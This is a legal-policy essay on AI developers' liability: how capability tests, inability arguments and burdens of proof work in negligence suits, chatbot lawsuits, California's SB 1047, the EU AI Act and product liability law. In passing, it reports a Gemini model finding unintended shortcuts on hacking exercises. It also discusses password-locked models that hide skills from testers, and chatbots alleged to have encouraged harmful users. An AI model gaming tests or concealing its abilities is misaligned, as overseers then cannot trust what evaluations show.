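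Google's argument that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability weakened with each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the company's 12 hardest hacking exercises and crossed an early-warning threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 a few months later, though it found an unintended shortcut on two of them. Google had by then retired its other cyber tests because they added little information. It expected this set to become too easy as well, so it had commissioned 13 new exercises, each simulating an attack from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was still below its danger level.

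A model's failure on harder tests supports the developer's claim only if the harm requires what the model failed to do, which is doubtful here. Google's danger level concerned how much a model could help people carry out serious attacks, and a person who can do one stage alone does not need a model that can do all of them. Gemini 3 Pro's failures are good evidence that it could not run such attacks unaided, but much weaker evidence that it could not help a person who took over when it got stuck, especially since it had just solved nearly all the exercises on individual stages.

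Google also acknowledges in its framework that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into testing them. A sceptic would therefore want to know how many stages of the 13 attacks the model completed, and how much further it got with a skilled person's help.

By 2026 this kind of argument was hard to make for the strongest models, given Mythos Preview's results in the UK institute's simulated network attack and Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5's hacking ability. A developer of such a model would struggle to name a task that a worm's author needs done and that the model reliably fails. The developer might find one in a harder attack, such as breaking into a well-defended network while staff try to stop the intrusion, but most criminals do not need to do that.

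Developers of these models have to argue for release on other grounds. Under Google's framework, a model that has reached a danger level for misuse may still be acceptable to release, depending on how well its safeguards work, how widely the company offers it, what other public models can do and how often similar harm has happened. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on access for trusted users and on how well its cyber safeguards resist attack. An outsider can test some of this by trying to break the safeguards, which is easier than confirming that an ability is missing.

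The developer of a small model can still make the inability argument if its model cannot exploit a flaw in a simple practice program even after fine-tuning, and a sceptic with a copy of the model could repeat the test. The worm company could make that argument only if its model were well behind the strongest ones. If it had released a model like Mythos 5, no jury that had read the developer's own announcement would believe the model could not write a worm.

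## Who must prove what in court

In an ordinary negligence suit, the worm company would not have to prove that its model was unable to write a worm. The victims bring the claim, so they carry the burden of proof, which means they must persuade the court to a required standard. That standard is usually a preponderance of the evidence, which *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes as a more than 50% likelihood that the claim is true. The victims must meet it for both carelessness and causation, and the company wins if the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced.

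The company still takes a risk if it offers no evidence. The victims first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in their favour, and van der Merwe and colleagues think some of it is easy to get. AI experts have publicly warned of serious misuse, and many developers acknowledge that it could happen, which helps to show that it was foreseeable. A jury that hears this evidence and no answer may well accept it. The company can answer partly with its test records, which need only leave the jury unconvinced that the company was careless, even if they don't show that the model was harmless.

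Courts decide on the evidence the parties bring, so they can find the same event unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in another. The fire in *Wagon Mound (No. 1)* also damaged two ships, whose owners sued separately. In *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the Privy Council held the same defendant liable to them because a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk of fire. In the first case, the dock's owners had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Their own men had been welding near the oil, so the argument would have implied that they had been careless too.

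Jurors normally consider each element of a claim separately, which helps plaintiffs. If jurors are 70% sure that the worm company was careless and 70% sure that its carelessness caused the damage, the victims have proved both points, even though the chance that both are true is only 49% if the two are independent. Doubts about the elements of a claim therefore don't add up against the plaintiff the way doubts about the steps of a safety case add up against the developer.

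Some awards require stronger proof. In California and Florida, for example, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages needs "clear and convincing" evidence of conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

### How sure the jury must be and how large the risk must be

A negligence case involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The jury must be more than 50% sure that the company was careless, but a careful company may have to guard against a harm that looked far less than 1% likely before release. Suppose the company's expert testifies that there was only one chance in 10,000 that someone would use the model to cause a catastrophe. Even if the jurors believe this, the company may lose, because one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe can be enough to call for precautions.

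Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known way of weighing a risk against the burden of avoiding it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk after the man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Hand called the probability of an accident P, the loss it would cause L, and the burden of adequate precautions B. Under this formula, a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which B is less than P × L.

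Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. P × L is $500 billion divided by 10,000, or $50 million, so a careful developer should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. A precaution that only halves the risk is worth up to $25 million.

Clean test results lower these figures, but not to zero, and the size of the drop depends on how good the tests are. Suppose the risk of 1 in 10,000 combines a 1% chance that the model has the dangerous ability with a 1% chance that somebody would then use it to cause the harm. The developer runs tests that would find the ability four times out of five if it were there, and they find nothing. The chance that the model has the ability falls to about 0.2%, and the justified spending on safeguards falls from $50 million to about $10 million. If the tests would have found the ability only one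 time in five, the justified spending would still be about $40 million.

Nobody can measure these three quantities well. Hand wrote two years later that only the cost of care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. For a harm that has never happened, the probability P is largely a guess, and a guess ten times higher would raise the justified spending from $50 million to $500 million. B, the cost of care, includes the useful answers that a filter wrongly blocks as well as the price of the filter. Judges usually tell jurors to decide what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them the formula.

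The formula still helps explain why a small risk can matter. In *Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, the risk of fire was slight, but the ship's engineer could have removed it at no cost by stopping the leak, so a reasonable person would not have ignored it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a worm doing $20 million of damage, a much smaller loss than $500 billion, would justify only $20,000 of precautions. But a filter against malicious code also guards against other kinds of cybercrime, and the company should count all the harm the filter would prevent.

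### What a developer ought to know

A developer cannot lower its burden by remaining ignorant. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers of asbestos insulation for failing to warn Clarence Borel, who worked with it from 1936 to 1969 and died of the resulting disease. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so they had to keep up with scientific discoveries about their products. They also had a duty to test, and the greater the danger, the more research they had to do. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it.

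*Borel* was a product case under Texas law, but its reasoning about knowledge also applies readily to negligence. So the worm company could not excuse a poor test by showing that its staff had never heard of fine-tuning. According to Choi, the law would expect even an unpaid hobbyist to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler knows, so not knowing a commonly used technique would be no excuse. But he says reasonable care does not require cutting-edge research, especially if few people use it in practice.

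The company might reply that its rivals tested no more thoroughly. A tug owner made a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Judge Hand's decisions. In March 1928 two of the owner's tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the gale, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug companies did not supply them. The court held the owner liable anyway. Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

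Industry custom helps plaintiffs more than it helps defendants. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat failure to follow safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that follows them has good evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the whole industry does too little.

Choi suggests that the rule for doctors and lawyers, whom courts judge by the customs of their profession, might fit AI developers better. A doctor who follows a respected minority school of thought meets that standard. Choi thinks the rule might suit a field whose practices are changing quickly, and it would make AI experts state in court what their customs are. It would also give developers much of the protection that *The T.J. Hooper* denied the tug owner. That seems risky when a few companies train the strongest models, because their practices would set the standard.

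Courts judge a defendant by what it should have known when it acted, which in product cases is usually when it sold the product. That date is clear when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps supplying it every day, so plaintiffs can argue that it should have acted on what it learned after release. Suppose the worm company read in June about a new method of getting exploits out of models, and the criminal used that method in September. The company would have a weak defence if it argued only that its testers didn't know about the method in January.

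### When the maker has to persuade the jury

Legislatures can shift the burden of proof by statute, and judges have also shifted parts of it in product liability cases. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), Ray Barker was hit by falling lumber after scrambling out of an unstable loader. The California Supreme Court said that a jury could find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court reasoned that most of the relevant evidence is technical and held by the maker.

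If a court applied *Barker* to the worm company, the victims would have to show that the product's design, such as its lack of a filter for malicious code, had caused their loss. The company would then have to persuade the jury that the design was worth its risks. It would not have to prove that the model could not write a worm, which it could hardly do after a worm had appeared. Clean test results would help the company less than in a negligence case, because *Barker* lets jurors judge the design with hindsight. Most states have not followed California in shifting the burden of proof to the company. They leave it with the injured person, who often also has to show that a safer design was feasible.

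Plaintiffs are already using *Barker*'s tests against AI companies. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in California in November 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the complaint relies on both consumer expectations and the balance of risks and benefits. It also alleges that the dangers were known or knowable when OpenAI released the model.

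New Jersey's highest court went further on knowledge in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). A girl's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a small child, and the company said it could not have known of the danger at the time. The court agreed that a maker need not warn of a danger nobody could have discovered, but it required the maker to prove that the information had not been reasonably available. Under that rule, an AI developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have known of the risk, and a record of thorough testing would be by far the best way to do so.

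The maker may also have to prove a user's misuse, which California's standard jury instructions treat as a defence. The maker must show that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it counts as the sole cause of the harm. This is difficult to prove for a product that millions of people use for whatever they like.

### Test results as expert evidence

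Jurors cannot judge for themselves whether a model's failure in a capture-the-flag exercise shows that it is safe, so each side will call experts. In federal court, before the jury hears an expert, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering the testimony to show the judge that it is more likely than not that the testimony would help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider, including whether anyone has tested and published the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other experts accept it.

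The error rate is the hardest of these for a developer to supply. A company can report how often its model failed an exercise without knowing how often such exercises miss an ability the model has. It could estimate this by trying its elicitation methods on models known to have a hidden skill, such as Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. If the methods recovered the skill in 45 of 50 such models, the company's expert could report that they missed one hidden skill in ten. That rate might not hold for ordinary abilities, but the judge would have a figure to assess.

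An expert also must not claim more than the data support. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with very large doses. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to exclude the experts' opinions because the gap between such studies and his illness was too great. A similar gap separates a proxy task from a real attack. A judge might let the worm company's expert say that the model failed certain exercises with certain tools, but not that nobody could have used it to write a worm. To support that broader claim, the expert would need evidence that a model that fails the exercises will also fail at a real attack.

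The same rule applies to the victims' expert. If she gets the model to write a computer worm a year after its release, and she tested the same version, she has shown that the model had this ability at release. She still has to explain why a careful developer would have found the ability before release with the methods available then.

The company may also offer its test records only to show what it had reason to believe. A reassuring report from competent testers can serve this purpose even if it turned out to be wrong. But the jury will want to know whether it was reasonable to trust the report, so the quality of the tests still matters.

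State courts have their own rules on expert testimony, and many of the suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. Judges there can also exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative or if the material the expert relies on does not support it.

### Information available elsewhere

Even a careless developer owes no damages if the harm would have happened anyway, so the developer will argue that the criminal could have found the same help in a textbook, on a hacking forum or from another model.

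Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some victims will never get this far. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal somebody's bank password, the victim may not learn that he used AI, let alone which model. If the model's records survive, they can be very good evidence. If a log shows a man who cannot program asking for a worm, pasting in the error messages and receiving corrected code for three weeks, it is hard to believe that he would have managed alone.

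Without such a log, the victims may have to rely on statistics, which have to show a large effect. Suppose 100 amateurs try to write a worm without a model and 10 succeed, while 14 of another 100 succeed with a model. The model accounts for only 4 of those 14 successes. If we know only that the criminal was one of the 14, the chance that he needed the model is 4 in 14, or about 29%. The chance passes 50% only when the model more than doubles the success rate. A federal appeals court used this arithmetic in 1995, when the *Daubert* case returned to it, and required the families to show that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

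In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, described above, the pooled estimate was that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, which gives the same 29%. On that evidence alone, a victim of somebody who had learned laboratory skills from a mid-2025 model would lose on causation. The trial does not settle whether such a victim could prove causation, because the upper end of the plausible range was a factor of 2.62, which would give 62% and be enough to win.

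A developer who argues that the information was available elsewhere admits that its model supplied the information. The argument is still a complete defence if the jury accepts it, and it does not depend on what the developer tested or foresaw. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where a model can do the work itself, than for tasks where the model only provides facts. It also fails against a claim that the model encouraged somebody, because a textbook containing the same information would not have given that encouragement.

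### What courts have decided about chatbots

Few claims against AI developers have reached a ruling on these questions. The most detailed ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not decide whether anyone was careless.

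Conway held that the mother had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. The defendants had no custody of the boy, and Conway found no authority for the mother's argument that their control of the app was enough to create a duty. But under Florida law a duty also arises when someone creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and is in a position to control it. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous, and Conway thought that releasing it to the public had created such a risk.

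Conway also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. If other courts make the same distinction, the worm's victims would do better to base their claims on the missing filter than on the worm's text. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to accept that so early in the case.

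The complaint alleged that several Google employees had studied the dangers its models posed to users, and that internal reports had revealed defects in the model on which Character.AI was supposedly built. Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. A clean test report could not have helped the defendants at that stage, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case does not weigh the defendant's evidence. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard any evidence.

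An April 2026 ruling bears on which risks a developer must have known about. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which, according to the complaint, confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Both estates sued OpenAI, one in state court and the other in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlapped with the state case. Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. One reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, and the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself might not be the same as the risk that he would hurt his mother.

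Seeborg was deciding where the cases should proceed, and he did not say whether either death was foreseeable. But his remark suggests that a court may describe the risk narrowly. A developer that tested how its model responded to suicidal users might have no evidence about users who were dangerous to others.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, only the parties' arguments can be reported. In their complaint, quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the parents call their son's death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI blames misuse and also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law reports that the company pointed to Adam Raine's statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

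That history is relevant to causation, but it does not defeat the claim by itself, because California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a death can have more than one substantial factor. OpenAI's misuse defence looks harder to prove. OpenAI cites the repeated advice to seek help, which may show that the company took some care but also suggests that it expected suicidal people to use the product.

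In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

The suits over the Florida State University shooting are at an early stage too. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026. According to News From The States, she alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT's answers to the suspected gunman, Phoenix Ikner, were the "foreseeable result" of a system designed to keep users engaged. She also alleges that OpenAI rushed its products to market without properly gauging the risk. One of the complaint's eight counts, listed in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person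 one should know is likely to misuse it. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

OpenAI has made two arguments. After Joshi sued, it argued about causation, saying that ChatGPT's answers contained information that people could find across public sources (LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026)). The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, instead calls the product's unsafe condition a "substantial factor" in the harm. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, as Law360 reports.

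OpenAI's argument about what it could have known may be weak against the claim that it had a duty. Conway explained in *Garcia* that duty under Florida law depends on whether the defendant created a general zone of risk, so a plaintiff need not show that the defendant could have predicted one man's plan. But her decision does not bind other judges, and her case did not involve a deliberate killing by a user. OpenAI's argument fits better under proximate cause, where Florida courts look at how the particular injury came about. The outcome on that issue may depend on what Ikner told the chatbot, since the complaint alleges that OpenAI should have seen from his messages where they were leading.

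In October the widow told the court that the First Amendment could not protect OpenAI either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court had apparently not ruled on the request to dismiss by early December.

State lawsuits put OpenAI's testing more directly in dispute. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge in the eight suits is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of releasing one model after another with too little safety testing, and Iowa has a separate count about how it tests autonomous agents. OpenAI's test results could matter as support for its public claims about safety, whether or not it could have foreseen a particular injury. The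 courts have so far dealt with preliminary matters; in September, for example, a judge returned Florida's suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

No American court appears to have weighed a developer's capability tests as evidence of what it could have foreseen. The nearest case is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's finding that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less.

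Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew the chatbot would make mistakes. The court answered that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would be strict liability, not negligence. Abungu and Weil would presumably say that such mistakes were foreseeable as a category, but the court's answer suggests that a plaintiff must still point to something the developer should have done differently.

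OpenAI also had an expert, whose evidence Walters did not try to rebut. According to the ABA Journal, the judge cited the expert's opinion that the company leads its industry in trying to reduce mistakes. This evidence was about OpenAI's efforts, not about what its model could do, and the judge relied on it mainly in finding that the company had not acted with "actual malice", a standard specific to defamation. Goldman thinks the case was too weak for others to learn much from it, since Walters admitted that he had suffered no damages. He also notes that if courts measure OpenAI against industry practice, a company of its size will in effect set its own standard. *The T.J. Hooper* gives future plaintiffs a way to contest that, but they will need their own experts to say what the whole industry should have been doing.

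## Laws that ask the developer to make the showing

The victim in a negligence case must prove that the developer was careless. A legislature can instead require the developer to show something about its model before release, as California's tried to do in 2024, or presume that the model is risky until the developer shows otherwise, as the European Union's AI Act does.

### California's original test

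State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and others expected to perform about as well. At the time, nobody was thought to have trained a model that large. The 20 March version required the developer to work out before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". If it could, it would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

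Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as amended that spring, a certifying developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. These capabilities were enabling a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, enabling cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, doing that much damage through the model's own criminal conduct, and causing other harms of comparable severity. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, which is a test of uplift.

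A capability also counted if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. The developer had to allow for later changes too, including new tools and the removal of safeguards. It could not rely on trained refusals or a filter, so it had to make what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. The worm company's weeks of failed requests would not have been enough to show inability.

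The developer also had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety". The bill gave no figure for the margin, but the developer's testing plan had to explain how it applied one, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. For cyberattacks, the developer had to judge how close a model came to enabling $500 million of damage, and a score on capture-the-flag exercises does not convert into dollars. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said the threshold would be extremely challenging to assess in preliminary testing (quoted in California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024, on the March text).

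A developer could also qualify by showing that its model was weaker than one already accepted as harmless. The new model had to score lower than the comparison model on all the relevant general benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The comparison model could be one that another determination already covered or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. This method took little work and suited a decision made before training. Wiener told the committee that a model's average performance follows predictably from the computation used to train it, but that performance on any individual task is less predictable. The dangerous abilities involve individual tasks. A model trained heavily on virology could score below an older model on every general benchmark and still know more about viruses. Mistakes could also spread, since a developer might compare its model with one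 that somebody had wrongly certified.

Some critics warned that developers could go to jail for getting the determination wrong. Brookings answers that perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. The bill also protected a developer that made a good-faith error before training, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the bill's other requirements. This did not protect a company that learned of its error only when a criminal misused the model six months after release.

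A developer that made an honest but unreasonable determination still owed all the duties it had hoped to avoid. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or reasonably foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. Under the bill, a risk or weakness was reasonably foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or a testing or standards body cited by the Institute or the Division.

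This is much more definite than the test a jury applies in a negligence case. The worm company could have checked its methods against published weaknesses before release. But the clause about other developers did not require them to have published anything, so, read literally, it could have counted against a company that missed something only a rival knew.

Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the timing a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model before training it. The Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could exclude a hazardous capability, and that most of them probably could not do so before training. Those developers could still train the model if they protected it against theft, kept the ability to shut it down and followed a detailed safety protocol. After training, they would test the model and could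 try again to certify that it lacked the capability. If they still could not, they could release it with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained. A developer that failed to show that its model lacked the capability therefore lost only an exemption from these duties.

### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable care"

By June the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption" with a different standard. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The text added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

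Neither standard specified a percentage. In the earlier example of a five-step safety argument, 95% confidence in each step gave about 77% confidence in the whole. A lawyer could have argued either way about whether 77% was reasonable assurance that a model lacked a weapon capability. But the new definition made it hard to read the bill as requiring proof.

Later that month lawmakers removed the exemption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) accepted the complaint that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some large models from a bill based on the idea that large models are inherently risky. Every developer of a covered model would now have to assess the model's risks.

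In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the change, writing that a developer whose model was less capable than the best non-hazardous models had previously needed only to point that out. He was right that the amendment put an unnecessary burden on developers of large but harmless models. But it also removed developers' reason to exaggerate what their tests could rule out, an advantage his argument did not mention.

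Developers still had to provide reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. This was the standard when the Caltech researchers called certification virtually impossible. Brookings answers that the bill did not require anyone to guarantee that every possible use was safe. That is a good answer to the objection as the critics worded it, but it does not settle whether developers could have given even reasonable assurance. The developer of a weak model probably could have based that assurance on test results. By 2026, the developer of one of the strongest models would have had to rely on the model's safeguards, at least for cyberattacks.

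In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm, so the sponsors wanted to make clear that the bill was about testing and reducing risk. The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

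An assurance is a promise about the model, while reasonable care is judged by what the developer did. A company that tests its model as well as anyone could and is still wrong has taken reasonable care, even though its assurance was false. Brookings thinks the change from assurance to reasonable care probably made the safety standard less rigorous but the law more certain, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. It also suspects that misleading claims about "proving" safety contributed to the change.

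The final text of California's *SB 1047* required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. They had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and they could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

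The Attorney General would have brought the case, and these provisions did not move the burden of proof to the developer. The bill had originally offered developers an exemption if they could show that a capability was absent. Six months later, it instead required them to look for the capability carefully. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate approved the amendments by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

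Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not say that developers would be unable to meet the standard. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but does not require them to show that a capability is absent.

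### The presumption in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such capabilities. This presumption holds unless the developer rebuts it with enough evidence.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will. Article 52 allows the provider to include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model keeps its classification. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce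 its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A provider that fails to persuade the regulator can still sell its model but has more duties, as under California's March text.

The Commission explained the procedure in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines put the burden of rebutting the presumption on the provider, which may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Because the provider's arguments have to accompany the notification, it may have to forecast how the model will perform once trained, which recreates part of California's catch-22.

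The arguments must be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Benchmark results, or forecasts of them, are the obvious evidence. A provider presumably could not succeed just by citing its filters or its small number of customers, because neither changes the model's capabilities.

The guidelines give examples of how the Commission weighs capability against size in deciding a different question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. A language model trained with more than 10²³ operations normally is. But the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well, and neither is one that only plays chess. These cases are easy because the developer built the model for one purpose and can show what it is for. A company that has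 trained a large general model on most of the internet cannot explain so simply why it could not help with a cyberattack.

Such a company might be able to show that its model is well behind the leaders, perhaps because the training went badly or the company used its computing power inefficiently. But a model can be far behind the leaders and still be dangerous. If a 2026 model can write working worms, it can still write them in 2028, even if the best models are much stronger by then. The Commission may still refuse the provider's request, because Article 52 requires the provider to show that the model presents no systemic risks. But the presumption rests on a comparison with other models, so rebutting it would not show that the model lacks any particular capability.

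No provider is publicly known to have succeeded with such arguments. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model's absence from the list would not by itself show that its provider had won an argument about capability. Success would not protect the provider from claims by the worm's victims. The Commission states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to liability law.

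### The Code's comparison with a reference model

If providers that accept the classification follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, regulators presume that they are meeting their duties under the Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's chapter on safety and security requires providers to assess four risks for every such model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Providers define acceptable levels of risk in advance, in terms of measurable capabilities, and then write a report justifying their conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable.

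The Code includes a shorter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model has normally been through the full assessment with acceptable results. The provider also needs to know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make a meaningful comparison, which is much easier for its own models than for a competitor's.

The new model has to pass three checks for the risk in question. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference between the models, such as in their tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk. A provider whose model passes does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that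 risk.

This is a better test than California's comparison of general performance. A model that was weak overall but unusually good at virology should fail it, because the benchmarks have to be relevant to the risk. The test also takes account of what people can do with the model. If the worm company connected an old model to a tool for running code, the risk of cyberattacks might increase even though the model's knowledge hadn't changed.

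Small improvements could still add up. If a provider could compare each model with the one before it, and each was 2% better, the tenth new model would be about 22% better than the original reference. Requiring a fully assessed reference model limits this drift. But the comparison depends on that first assessment, so if the testers failed to elicit a dangerous ability from the reference model, they may miss it in the new one for the same reason.

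### When the defendant has to disprove fault or defect

The AI Act regulates developers but does not provide compensation for the people their models harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does, for products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Only individuals can claim, so a company hit by the worm would get nothing under the directive. Somebody who lost family photographs might be compensated, but individuals cannot claim for data they used professionally.

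The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model's ability to write malicious code might not be a defect in itself, since security researchers need it, but supplying it to everyone without a filter might be.

Several rules make this easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its capability tests. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In a technically complex case, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect needs to show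 only that one is likely, and the court will then presume it. The court can presume causation in the same way. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the knowledge available in the world, not what the company's own staff knew. The EU's Court of Justice read the previous directive in a similar way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), adding that the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court in that case, thought it unreasonable, for example, to expect a European manufacturer to know about research published in Chinese in a local journal by a researcher in Manchuria.

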